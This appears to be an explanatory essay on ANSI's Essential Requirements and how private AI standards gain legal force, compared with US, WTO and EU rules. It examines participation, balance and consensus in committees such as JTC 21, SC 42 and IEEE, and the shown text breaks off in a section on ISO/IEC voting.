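# The ANSI Essential Requirements and the legitimacy of private AI standards

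## What the requirements are and how private standards gain legal force

A technical standard is a document that sets out an agreed way of doing something, such as measuring a quantity, building a part or running a process. In the United States, private organisations write most standards, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit body founded in 1918, oversees a large part of that work. ANSI accredits other organisations, including engineering societies, trade associations and some public laboratories, if their procedures meet minimum rules known as the Essential Requirements. It does not write standards itself. A standard developed under those procedures can become an American National Standard. ANSI's *ASD Compliance Webinar 2025* (2025) counts about 14,000 of them.

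These rules have become relevant to artificial intelligence because legislators now rely on privately written documents about how to manage the risks of an AI system or run the company that builds it. If a company can meet a legal duty by following such a document, outsiders have good reason to ask who wrote it and how. The Essential Requirements describe a fair procedure in unusual detail, so they are a useful test even for standards committees that ANSI does not supervise.

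### Who does what at ANSI

ANSI's Executive Standards Council accredits standards developers. An applicant must be a legal entity and submit its written procedures. ANSI announces the application in its bulletin, *Standards Action*, so that the public can comment, and the Council then decides whether the procedures satisfy the Essential Requirements. An accredited developer can write its own procedures, but they must meet ANSI's minimum requirements. For example, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a federal agency and an accredited developer. Its information technology laboratory's *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025) make the latest Essential Requirements the final controlling document on every procedural question.

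An audit director, whom the Council supervises, checks that developers follow their accredited procedures. Audits take place periodically or on special request, for example after an appeal. If a developer fails to correct a fault, the Council gives at least thirty days' notice and then withdraws the accreditation and the approval of every American National Standard that depended on it. A developer that maintains no American National Standards must resubmit its procedures every five years and explain why it still needs accreditation.

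Individual standards go to a different group, the Board of Standards Review. The Board checks the developer's file for evidence that the developer announced the project, reached consensus, tried to resolve objections and completed any appeals. It does not redo the technical work. If no objections are outstanding, approval can be an administrative step. Some developers, which ANSI calls Audited Designators, may designate their own standards as American National Standards without going to the Board, provided they undergo regular audits.

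The Board has one duty that goes beyond checking procedure. Under ANSI (2025), it must refuse a standard that it finds contrary to the public interest, unfair in its provisions or unsuitable for national use. But the Board's evidence consists almost wholly of procedural records, so it is hard to see how it would reach such a finding about a contested AI standard unless an objector had already made the case.

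### The ten requirements

The current edition dates from January 2025. In February 2026, ANSI (2026) told developers that this edition "remains in effect without change" and had them certify their compliance for the year. The document's ten requirements spell out its central idea of due process, which gives any party with a direct and material interest the right to state a position and the reasons for it, to have that position considered, and to appeal.

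1. Openness: all directly and materially interested parties may take part, without undue financial barriers and without having to join an organisation in order to vote.
2. Lack of dominance: no single interest category, individual or organisation may dominate the process to the exclusion of other viewpoints.
3. Balance: the developer seeks participants from diverse interest categories, such as producers, users and the general interest.
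4. Coordination and harmonisation: the developer makes a good-faith effort to resolve conflicts with existing and proposed American National Standards.
5. Notification: the developer announces its work in time, and in suitable media, for interested parties to join in.
6. Consideration of views and objections: the developer gives prompt attention to written comments from participants and from the public.
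7. Consensus vote: the developer documents its evidence of consensus, which includes a vote of the consensus body, the group whose members vote on the draft.
8. Appeals: the developer provides a realistic and impartial way to challenge any procedural action or failure to act.
9. Written procedures: written rules govern the work, and any interested party can obtain them.
10. Compliance with ANSI's policies: the developer follows ANSI's common rules on matters such as patents, commercial terms, competition law and record-keeping.

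The tenth requirement limits what a standard can contain. An American National Standard may not require anyone to buy a proprietary product or use a particular testing laboratory or certifier. It may call for independent testing in general terms, on grounds of health, safety or environmental protection. So a committee that included AI auditing firms could write a safety standard that requires an outside audit, but the standard could not name those firms as the auditors to use.

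The requirements also define conflict between standards narrowly. Two standards conflict if following one, in a way it allows, would prevent someone from properly following the other. Overlap alone is not a conflict, but the Board does not approve a duplicate of an existing American National Standard without a compelling need.

### Three related lists

American administrative policy, trade law and European law contain lists similar to ANSI's. Writers on AI standards often treat them all as one, but while the lists overlap a good deal, each serves a different purpose.

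The American counterpart is Circular A-119, an instruction to federal agencies from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. The latest revision (OMB, 2016) defines a "voluntary consensus standards body" by five attributes: openness, balance, due process, an appeals process and consensus. The definition does not require ANSI accreditation, though accreditation is useful evidence that a body meets it.

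In 2000, the World Trade Organization (WTO) Committee on Technical Barriers to Trade adopted six principles for bodies that develop international standards. The principles help to fill a gap in the WTO's agreement on technical barriers, which requires governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, with some exceptions, but does not list the bodies whose standards count as international. OMB reprints the principles in full as an annex to the Circular.

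Europe's list is in Recital 2 of Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standardisation. The recital names seven founding principles and attributes them to the WTO, but its list differs slightly from the WTO committee's. It adds voluntary application and independence from special interests, and omits the committee's concern for developing countries.

| Subject | ANSI: ten requirements | OMB: Circular A-119 | WTO committee: six principles | EU Regulation 1025/2012: recital 2 |
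|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Openness; lack of dominance; balance | Openness; balance | Openness; impartiality | Openness; independence from special interests |
| Information | Notification; written procedures | Part of openness and due process | Transparency | Transparency |
| Decision | Consideration of views; consensus vote | Due process; consensus | Consensus | Consensus |
| Challenge | Appeals | Appeals process | No separate principle | No separate principle |
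| Fit with other standards | Coordination and harmonisation | Not in the definition | Coherence | Coherence |
| Usefulness | Not among the ten | Not in the definition | Effectiveness and relevance | Efficiency |
| Other | ANSI's policies | Patent-licensing policy | Development dimension | Voluntary application |

ANSI and the WTO committee define openness very differently. For ANSI, it means that an interested company, agency or individual can take part directly. For the WTO committee, it means that membership is open to the relevant bodies of all WTO members, and the committee expects each country to speak through a single delegation where possible. A standards committee made up of national delegations can therefore satisfy the WTO's principle without giving an individual researcher a seat. The WTO's impartiality principle is mostly about not favouring particular suppliers, countries or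 regions. The WTO text asks committees to take account of all parties' views, but it has no requirement like ANSI's to seek a spread of producers, users and others among the people who vote.

Annex II of *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) sets separate criteria for information and communication technology specifications from outside the official standards bodies. It covers those developed by a non-profit professional society, trade association or other membership organisation. One criterion is open decision-making, accessible to all interested parties in the affected markets. Meeting the criteria makes a specification eligible for use in public purchasing, but does not make it a harmonised standard, the kind that the European Commission requests in support of EU law.

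### Where ANSI's rules bind

The Essential Requirements apply only to activities aimed at approving, revising, reaffirming or withdrawing an American National Standard. They bind only developers that want that title for a given document. Most of the AI standards that regulators discuss come from committees the requirements don't cover.

The leading international committee is SC 42, the artificial intelligence subcommittee of JTC 1, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run jointly. Its best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. National bodies vote in SC 42 under ISO and IEC's own directives. ANSI, the American national body, relies on a technical advisory group to work out the US position. For SC 42, that group sits within INCITS, an accredited developer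 for information technology, and follows a separate set of ANSI procedures for international work. Those procedures also require openness and due process, but they cover only how the United States decides its vote, which is one among many, so even a flawless US process cannot show that SC 42 as a whole was balanced.

An ISO/IEC text can enter the American system later, through national adoption. When a developer proposes it as an American National Standard, the Essential Requirements apply to the adoption. ANSI has an expedited procedure for adopting an identical text, which can end in administrative approval. The American National Standard title then certifies how Americans adopted the text and is not evidence of how the international committee wrote it.

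CEN and CENELEC, two of the three official European standards organisations, set up the corresponding European committee, JTC 21, in 2021. The committee drafts the standards that the Commission requested for the EU AI Act, including EN 18286 on quality management. CEN and CENELEC work through national members under their own internal regulations. Industry consortia such as MLCommons, which publishes AI benchmarks, also set their own rules. Outsiders may use ANSI's requirements to judge any of these bodies, but a consortium that falls short of them has broken no ANSI rule unless it also sought to have its work designated an American National Standard.

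IEEE, the engineers' professional association, is the harder case because it is an accredited developer but also publishes standards that never become American National Standards. ANSI warns that it has not approved every standard from an accredited developer. IEEE 7000-2021, the lead document of IEEE's AI ethics series, describes a process for drawing out the ethical values of a system's stakeholders and tracing them through to design requirements. It does not appear to be an American National Standard. The catalogue entry from IEEE (2021) lists approval by IEEE's own board on 16 June 2021 and publication that September, but no ANSI approval. ANSI's web shop lists the document, IEEE (2021), as "IEEE 7000-2021", without the ANSI prefix that often marks an American National Standard. Neither entry is conclusive, since catalogues omit things. The designation applies to individual documents,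 so the other standards in the series would each need the same check.

IEEE 7000 has international status. According to the foreword to the joint edition, IEEE (2021), JTC 1 adopted the text by a fast-track procedure under a cooperation agreement between ISO and IEEE. The responsible subcommittee was SC 7, which handles software and systems engineering, so it is wrong to cite the standard as a product of "the ISO AI committee", SC 42. IEEE's accreditation alone does not show that ANSI approved the standard.

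### How a voluntary standard acquires legal effect

A standard gains legal force only when a public authority attaches some consequence to it, not when a committee votes for it. The authorities that matter for AI do this in quite different ways.

The broadest American instrument is the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995. It directs federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards in regulation and purchasing instead of standards the government writes for itself, unless that would be unlawful or "otherwise impractical". Circular A-119, which explains how to apply the Act, defines "impractical" broadly to cover a standard that would fail to serve the agency's needs, be inadequate or ineffectual, or be less useful than another. An agency that chooses a government standard must report its reasons to OMB, through NIST. The Circular gives standards bodies no new grounds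 to sue.

The preference is strong, but the agency still decides whether to use a standard. OMB tells agencies to consider how much protection a standard provides for public health, welfare, safety and the environment, and how faithfully the standards body followed the five procedural attributes. It also asks for less scrutiny of standards that set terminology or measurement methods than of those based on "less objective" factors. This distinction is useful for AI because one document may contain both a definition of a test metric and a judgement about how much bias is tolerable, and only the definition is a good candidate for light review.

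Agencies may sometimes use standards developed outside the voluntary consensus system. If no suitable voluntary consensus standard exists, an agency may use one from another kind of body. If the consensus standards would not meet its needs, it may use a document from outside the system that the market has widely adopted. A consortium's AI specification could therefore become part of American regulation even if it was developed without a balance of interests or an appeals process, provided the agency could defend the choice.

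An agency usually makes a standard binding through incorporation by reference, which means its regulation names the document and gives the text legal force without reproducing it. Federal law requires that such material be reasonably available to the people it affects. OMB has agencies consider the price of a copy and whether the developer will offer free read-only access during the comment period, but a high price or lack of free access does not rule a standard out. A regulation incorporates a particular edition, and OMB recommends a review every three to five years. ANSI withdraws an American National Standard that nobody has revised or reaffirmed within ten years, and normally acts after five. An old edition can therefore remain binding after its developer has replaced or abandoned it, which is a serious drawback in a field that changes as fast as AI.

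Several states have taken a lighter approach and offer companies a defence. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bans certain deliberate misuses of AI. A company can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's risk management profile for generative AI, or with "another nationally or internationally recognized" risk management framework. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, as first enacted, named ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework in a similar defence. Colorado's legislature postponed the act in 2025 before its duties began, so the original text may not reflect what binds companies there in late 2026. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they incorporate national and international standards into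 their safety frameworks, but it doesn't offer a similar defence.

The Texas defence depends on whether a framework is recognised. It does not require that the framework was developed through an open, balanced process with a right of appeal. NIST's framework is a government publication and did not come from a consensus body. A company could rely on it, or on a well-known private framework, without anyone checking how it was developed.

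The European route is the most formal. The Commission issues a request, the European standards organisations accept it, and a committee such as JTC 21 drafts the standard. If the Commission finds that the standard satisfies its request, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Article 40 of the AI Act grants a presumption of conformity only after this publication. Authorities then presume that a high-risk AI system that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider may comply another way, but must then demonstrate compliance without the presumption. An international standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 does not create the presumption on reputation alone. Article 40 also directs participants in the drafting to seek a balanced representation of interests, so the AI Act already contains a provision similar to one of ANSI's requirements.

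This system may soon change. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation that would repeal the 2012 one (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). The Commission expects it to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026). It would set firmer deadlines, make more use of outside specifications under safeguards, and let other standards organisations contribute where a need is urgent or highly specialised. It would also strengthen duties to include small firms, civil society and academia. Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published in December with the backing of two other business groups, welcomes the aims but calls for stronger representation of small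 firms. Parliament and the Council have yet to adopt the proposal, so the 2012 Regulation still applies.

### Three senses of legitimacy

Whether a private standard deserves any of these legal effects depends on its legitimacy, meaning the grounds on which people who had no vote on a rule should accept it. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two grounds in his work on the European Union. Input legitimacy comes from the participation of the people a decision affects, and output legitimacy comes from results that serve them well. Vivien Schmidt added a third, throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process between participation and results is transparent, accountable and open to those with something to say.

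Most of ANSI's requirements concern input (openness, balance and the ban on dominance) or throughput (notification, the handling of objections, the vote, appeals and written procedures). Very little in them concerns output, apart from the Board of Standards Review's duty to refuse a standard that is contrary to the public interest. ANSI can require so little on output because the title "American National Standard" does not by itself oblige anyone to follow the standard.

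Once a standard carries legal weight, somebody else has to judge the standard itself. An American agency does so when it weighs the protection a standard offers, and the European Commission can do so when it assesses a European standard before citing it. Texas has no equivalent step, so a company there can invoke a recognised framework without any official first deciding whether following it makes anyone safer.

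## Openness and balance: who may take part and who does

Input legitimacy depends on who helps write a standard. ANSI's three rules on participation require openness, balance and lack of dominance. A committee can satisfy one rule and fail another, though people often treat them as the same.

### What the three rules require

Openness means that anyone with a direct and material interest may take part. ANSI bans undue financial barriers and membership conditions, and it forbids developers to restrict voting unreasonably to people with technical qualifications. A trade union lawyer without such qualifications could therefore seek a vote on a standard for hiring software, if the union's members had a direct enough stake in it.

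Balance refers to the mix of people who vote. Each voting member belongs to an interest category, and the developer must consider at least three: producer, user and general interest. It can add others, such as consumers, labour, regulators or testing laboratories. The general interest category is only for people whose interests no other category covers.

Under ANSI's historical criteria, no interest category should hold more than one third of the seats in a consensus body that deals with safety-related standards, or a majority in one that deals with other standards. A developer can ask ANSI to approve a different formula. If a body exceeds the usual limits without such approval, the developer must try to recruit the missing interests, but the rules do not require it to suspend work until they join.

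ANSI defines dominance as "a position or exercise of dominant authority, leadership, or influence" that shuts out fair consideration of other views. It can come from superior leverage or strength as well as superior representation, so counting seats may not reveal it. A body in which producers hold 60% of the seats is unbalanced even if they listen carefully to everyone else. A company with one seat could dominate a balanced body if it wrote the drafts and the other members lacked the time to challenge them.

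A membership list is enough to check balance, but dominance is much harder to detect. ANSI requires no test for dominance unless a directly and materially interested party alleges it in writing. This leaves the participants who are being shut out to make the complaint, and they often have the least time and experience.

Balance depends heavily on how the developer classifies members. ANSI's usual practice is to classify members, including consultants, by the interests of the employer or sponsor they represent, so a consultant whom a chip maker pays to attend is classified with the chip makers. Members must disclose outside funding that might affect their classification, and interested parties can ask for each member's name, affiliation and category. A developer may not create categories to avoid the balance requirement.

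### How steel producers packed an open meeting

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) shows what can happen when a process is open but has no effective check on balance. The case concerned the National Electrical Code, which is revised every three years by the National Fire Protection Association, a private body. Many states and cities adopt the code into law with little or no change. The code permitted steel conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through a building. In 1980 a manufacturer of plastic conduit proposed that the next edition permit its product too. One of the association's professional panels agreed, and the proposal went to the annual meeting, where a simple majority of the members present would decide.

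Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, planned with others in the industry to fill the meeting with opponents. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. Allied recruited 155 of them, including employees from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The steel interests paid more than $100,000 for the recruits' membership, registration and attendance. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them when to vote. None of the recruits spoke at the meeting to explain their opposition. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

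The plastic manufacturer appealed to the association's board, which found that the steel group had circumvented the rules but not violated them, and let the vote stand. A jury agreed that Allied had broken none of the association's rules, but found that it had subverted the consensus process and unreasonably restrained trade. The jury set damages of $3.8 million, subject to tripling under antitrust law. The Supreme Court rejected Allied's argument that its campaign deserved the immunity that protects lobbying of a government. It held that "literal compliance" with an association's rules did not by itself make the conduct valid, because the benefits of private standards depend on safeguards against bias by members with an economic interest in the outcome.

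The vote count also shows the weakness of numerical limits. If all 230 recruits voted, they cast about 29% of the 784 votes, which is below ANSI's stricter limit of one third. Without them, and with everyone else voting the same way, the proposal would have passed by 390 to 164. A proper classification would also have counted any steel employees who were already members, so the industry's share may have been higher. Still, the facts would have supported a complaint about dominance better than one about balance.

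Allied's motives were mixed. The jury found that it acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe, and concern about toxic fumes in high-rise fires had a scientific basis. The association approved plastic conduit for buildings of fewer than three storeys in its 1984 code, and for all buildings in 1987. An AI company could be in a similar position if it opposed a costly test that it also sincerely thought was useless. ANSI's classification by interest helps here because nobody has to work out which motive was the real one.

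### Counting the members of JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) is the best-known attempt to measure who writes Europe's AI standards. The organisation, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, identified 143 people who appeared to be involved in JTC 21. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. The other 29 fell outside these groups.

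For a body of 143, ANSI's historical limits would cap any single category at 47 seats on a safety-related standard and 71 on any other. The AI Act's standards are meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, which is a good reason to apply the stricter limit. Whether JTC 21 would pass depends heavily on how one groups the 78. The last two rows of the table are hypothetical.

| Grouping of the 78 | Largest category | Share of 143 | One-third limit (47) | Majority limit (71) |
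|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporations and consultancies together | 78 | 55% | Exceeds | Exceeds |
| Corporations and consultancies separate | 54 | 38% | Exceeds | Within |
| Corporations split equally into producers and users; all consultants counted as producers | 51 | 36% | Exceeds | Within |
| Corporations split into 47 producers and 7 users; consultancies separate | 47 | 33% | Within | Within |

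If consultants had their own category, moving just seven corporate members from "producer" to "user" would meet both limits. The move might be justified, because the corporate members come from sectors as different as telecoms, medical devices and cybersecurity. A company that builds someone else's AI model into a medical scanner, for example, is both a user of the model and a producer of the scanner. ANSI forbids categories created to avoid balance, but "user" is one of the three categories it tells every standards developer to consider.

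A separate category for consultants is harder to defend, because ANSI would classify them by the interests they represent. Nobody outside JTC 21 can classify its consultants this way because, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, they do not have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent.

The count relies on a list that the researchers acknowledge is incomplete. They searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added some whom other people's posts or conference profiles described as members. They could not confirm every name. They see no reason to expect bias in who reports membership, but consultants have more reason than most to advertise a seat on the committee because they sell their expertise.

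Even so, counting the missing names probably would not bring the committee within the stricter limit. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200. If the total was 200, all 78 industry and consulting experts were genuine members, and every missing expert came from outside those two groups, their combined share would still be 39%.

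The European Commission's account has changed. In January 2025 it acknowledged that most participants came from industry and called this a "functional feature" of technical standards. In February 2026 the Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. It was replying to an inquiry that the European Ombudsman (2026) closed in November without finding maladministration.

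Both accounts could be true if membership changed or if the two counts used different categories. The label "independents" is ambiguous because self-employed consultants might well choose it. The results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission's reply gives neither the response rate nor the numbers in each group. The Commission holds no official statistics on affiliation because the platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert. Under ANSI's disclosure rule, an interested party could answer most of these questions by asking for the membership list.

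A deeper problem with the comparison to ANSI is that the 143 people are not a consensus body. Experts discuss and draft in working groups, but national standards bodies cast the formal votes, and each forms its position in a national "mirror committee". The closest equivalent to ANSI's test would be to examine every mirror committee, but only a few countries publish a list of their members.

Corporate Europe Observatory examined national committees in the Netherlands, France and Britain. Industry supplied 30 of the 52 listed members in the Netherlands and more than half of the members in France and Britain. The British committee had two civil society members out of 89. These figures suggest that industry's numerical advantage is at least as large in the national committees that decide countries' votes, though three countries are too few to represent all of Europe.

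A large company can also appear in several delegations at once by joining the national body of each country where it has a branch. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three delegations. This gives the company influence over how those countries form and explain their positions, but not three votes, because a head of delegation must present the position that the national committee agreed. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who made similar points and turned out to have the same line manager. Counting participants by interest category or by country would not reveal this.

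### SC 42 and IEEE

SC 42, the international AI committee, also works through national bodies. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) reports 49 participating and 26 observing countries, about 15% more than a year earlier. Over a third of the national bodies are from developing countries. About 250 of the committee's more than 800 experts attend its plenary meetings, half of them online.

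This is a good record by the WTO committee's idea of openness, which is about countries. But the plan has no breakdown by employer or interest, so it doesn't show whether participation is balanced in ANSI's sense. The distinction between country and employer matters even for the leadership. The business plan identifies SC 42's first chair as American, while Corporate Europe Observatory identifies the chair in early 2025 as a vice president of Huawei's research arm.

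The membership of SC 42 also affects Europe, since JTC 21 can adopt ISO/IEC standards directly. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) warn in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* that this may further dilute the influence of weaker European participants, who then compete with experts worldwide. The European consumer, environmental, labour and small-business organisations that receive EU funding have a right to take part in European committees, though not to vote, but they have no automatic right to join ISO or IEC work.

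The participants in an IEEE project are either individuals or organisations with one vote each, not national delegations. An academic can join an individual-based project without first persuading a national committee, and people who are not members of IEEE's standards association can pay a fee to vote in a single ballot. These rules are much closer to ANSI's idea of openness than participation through national delegations is.

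When individuals vote, one company can hold several votes through its employees, so classifying members by employer or sponsor becomes very important. Giving each organisation one vote prevents a company from holding several, but it excludes researchers who represent only themselves. It also makes a small charity pay for an organisational seat when it might have sent one volunteer. A regulator should ask which voting method was used for a given standard, because IEEE's accreditation does not show it.

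### What participants report

Membership lists cannot show who does the work. The most useful evidence on this comes from *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025), for which two Oxford researchers, Roberts and Ziosi, conducted 50 semi-structured interviews. They chose members of the traditional standards bodies, members of rival institutions such as industry consortia, and people in government and companies who use standards. Their case study was fairness in large language models. The sample was not random, so it can show how influence works but not how common each problem is.

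Some interviewees were positive, and one called AI standard-setting the most diverse standards process they had taken part in. But interviewees also described civil society, small and medium-sized companies, and countries of the Global South as under-represented. Delegations from the Global North were larger and more active, while Global South members often abstained from votes because they had followed less of the work. A country can therefore be one of the 49 participants in SC 42 and still have little effect on the committee's standards.

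Several interviewees said that some established technology companies had gained great influence by placing experts in several national committees. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources described the same method. This agreement makes the claim more credible, although both investigations relied on insiders and may have interviewed some of the same people.

Interviewees also said that OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent. Internet companies needed common standards for their products to work together, but a language model can run without an ISO standard on fairness. The newer companies also had no tradition of standards work and preferred faster-moving bodies. This complicates the usual complaint about "Big Tech", because a committee may have too many people from established technology companies and still have too few who know how the most advanced models are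 built.

### The cost of a seat and the need for expertise

The main barrier seems to be time. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another contrasted well-paid company experts who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five. Eighty hours may be an exaggeration, but even a 40-hour week would give the company expert eight times as many hours. A source at a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to documents. ANSI's ban on undue financial barriers covers fees well enough, but it is much less clear that it covers unpaid time.

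Industry's defenders reply that standards need people who understand the products. Dissenting from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in Allied Tube, Justice Byron White wrote that legislatures rely on private standards bodies because their members have expert knowledge. Most of those experts design, make or sell the products, he argued, and discouraging them would make the standards worse. The European Commission takes a similar view of JTC 21. It rejected a proposal to apply its own expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to the committee because those rules would exclude companies that provide AI systems.

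This is a strong argument for including industry, but not for giving it a majority. The argument also assumes that the knowledge a committee needs is mostly technical. An American rule of thumb flags possible discrimination when one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the most favoured group's. Roberts and Ziosi report one expert's view that it would be illegal in Britain to deploy a system that followed a standard based on this rule. A committee of excellent engineers could easily miss this. Many civil society groups, by contrast, know discrimination law or consumer protection well but have few people who can comment on a test metric, and even fewer who know the drafting procedure.

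Public money can help with both problems, and the EU already provides some. According to the European Commission, the EU grants an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer organisation ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 to the trade union confederation ETUC. Small Business Standards receives €1.65 million. These sums cover all of the organisations' standards work, of which AI is a small part.

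The funded groups' roles give them influence over the drafts that a headcount misses, but no formal vote. Small Business Standards leads the JTC 21 working group that handles risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC has experts in every working group. ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness. According to CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization* (2024), the task group aims for all interested groups to participate effectively and have their concerns duly considered.

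Other schemes take less time. NIST and Britain's AI Standards Hub have run pilots that collect comments from a wider public on drafts and pass those comments to the committees. Some civil society interviewees in the Oxford study doubted that anything short of full participation would give them meaningful influence.

Wider participation can also slow a committee down. Some interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that people who could attend only occasionally reopened questions the committee had nearly settled. This is a reason to fund fewer people for longer, since an expert who attends every meeting for two years is likely to achieve more than a series of newcomers.

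## Consensus, due process and appeals: what happens to an objection

Most of the people an AI standard affects will never join the committee that writes it. They can still object to the draft, and much of ANSI's procedure deals with how the developer must respond. In a hypothetical case, an accredited developer is writing a standard for testing AI software that reads chest X-rays. A patients' group wants the standard to require separate error rates by sex and age group, because a good average can hide bad results for some patients.

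### One objection, from first notice to last appeal

The group can first comment when the project starts. The developer sends ANSI a notice that explains the need for the standard and lists the groups it is likely to affect. ANSI publishes the notice in *Standards Action*, and a 30-day comment period begins. If the group writes to ask for more information or a discussion, the developer must reply in writing within 30 days of the comment deadline.

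The group cannot normally force a meeting at this stage. ANSI requires one only if a commenter asserts that the project duplicates or conflicts with another existing or proposed American National Standard. The developer then has 90 days to hold the meeting, and the outcome is not binding unless the developer agrees.

Public review of the draft comes later and, under NIST's procedures, lasts at least 30 days if *Standards Action* can print the full text, 45 days if anyone can get an electronic copy within a day of asking, and 60 days otherwise. The developer may run the review alongside the final ballot, which saves time but means that some members may vote before they see the public's objections.

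The developer must try to resolve the group's objection and must tell the group in writing what it decided and why. It can reject the group's idea, but ANSI treats a public comment as resolved only if the commenter accepts the proposed resolution. The developer must also tell the group how to appeal, and must report the objection and its attempt to resolve it to the whole consensus body. Members can then respond, confirm their votes or change them. Having the objection reported is probably the most valuable right an outsider has in the process, because it puts the argument in front of everyone who has a vote.

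If the developer accepts the objection and makes a substantive change to the draft, it must issue a new announcement for public comment. Replacing "should" with "shall" counts as a substantive change.

If the developer rejects the objection, the group can appeal to the developer. ANSI requires developers to hear procedural appeals, which include complaints that a technical issue did not receive due process, but lets them choose whether to hear technical appeals. The group could therefore complain that the committee ignored its evidence about older patients. It could complain that the committee read the evidence and drew the wrong conclusion only if the developer hears technical appeals.

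The group must also have a direct and material interest, and must prove that the developer's action or inaction has harmed or will harm it. Patients whose X-rays the software will read have a plausible case, but a statistician whose only complaint is that the test is badly designed probably does not. The developer can charge a fixed and reasonable fee, but must provide a way to request a waiver or reduction.

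The developer can submit its final evidence to ANSI only after these appeals are over. The Board of Standards Review examines every submitted standard that has unresolved objections. It must refuse a standard that is unfair, unsuitable for national use or contrary to the public interest, so the group would be wise to argue on one or more of these three grounds from its first comment. If the Board approves the standard, the group can appeal within ANSI. Audited Designators are exempt from reporting unresolved objections to the Board, and complaints about them go to the Executive Standards Council.

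Objections can also be raised after approval. Anyone with a direct and material interest whom the standard has harmed, or will harm, may ask the Board at any time to withdraw it for cause. The grounds include the same three substantive ones. The developer has 30 days to respond, and the losing side can take the Board's decision to ANSI's Appeals Board. This could matter a good deal for AI, because a weakness in a test may become obvious only after hospitals have used the software for a year.

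### How few votes a consensus needs

ANSI defines consensus as substantial agreement among directly and materially interested parties. This means more than a simple majority but not necessarily unanimity. The developer must also consider all objections and try to resolve them. Each developer proposes its own numerical test for consensus. In ANSI's example, a majority of the consensus body must return ballots, including abstentions, and at least two thirds of those who vote yes or no must approve.

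Suppose a body has 30 members, 20 return ballots and 4 of the 20 abstain. Turnout is sufficient because 20 is more than half of 30. Two thirds of the remaining 16 is 10.7, so the draft needs 11 approvals, or 37% of the body. If only 16 members returned ballots and 4 of them abstained, 8 approvals would be enough, or 27% of the body.

Members may stay silent because they are content with the draft or because they had no time to read it, and the vote count does not show which. The duty to answer objections and report them to the voters therefore protects a minority more than the two-thirds threshold does.

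Developers can reach consensus through a canvass, which is a ballot of listed interested parties, instead of a standing committee. NIST's information technology laboratory adopted procedures for this in July 2025. The laboratory writes to the organisations and individuals it knows the standard will affect, and to any others who have come forward, and gives them at least 30 days to reply. Those who agree to take part become the consensus body. They then have 30 days to vote, and any of them can request one 15-day extension for a legitimate reason. A "no" vote without reasons does not count towards the result. The laboratory sends unresolved objections back to the voters for another 30 days, and anyone who does not respond keeps their original vote.

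NIST's threshold is stricter than ANSI's example. A draft needs approval from two thirds of those voting and from a majority of the whole list, not counting abstentions and invalid responses. In the body of 30, a draft would need 14 approvals out of 26 instead of 11 out of 16, so members who fail to reply make approval harder. Anyone who misses two ballots in a row loses their vote.

A canvass costs little to join and does not require months of meetings, which were the main barrier for civil society groups on the AI committees. But participants see the draft only once it is complete, so they have less influence over what the standard covers. NIST wrote its interest categories for biometrics, so they would need changing for most AI work. They include vendors, forensic practitioners and the owners of fingerprint identification systems. In a canvass on hiring software, job applicants would have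 to go under "general interest".

NIST's appeals procedure is more specific than ANSI's minimum. An objector has 30 days to complain about an action, and the laboratory has 30 days to answer. If they cannot settle the matter, it goes to a panel of three people with no stake in it, at least two of whom must be acceptable to each side. The objector must prove harm and show that the proposed remedy would work, while NIST must show that it followed its procedures.

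### Objections at ISO/IEC and IEEE

ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, reached through a process that tries to reconcile conflicting arguments. This sounds more demanding than ANSI's definition, since a single important interest could prevent consensus. In practice, though, the committee's chair judges whether opposition is important and sustained enough to do so.

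An international standard needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote, at both the draft and final draft stages, according to ISO's June 2026 bulletin (ISO, 2026). The ISO/IEC Directives, the two organisations' joint rulebook, have also long required approval from two thirds of the committee's participating members. They exclude abstentions from the count, along with negative votes that give no technical reasons.

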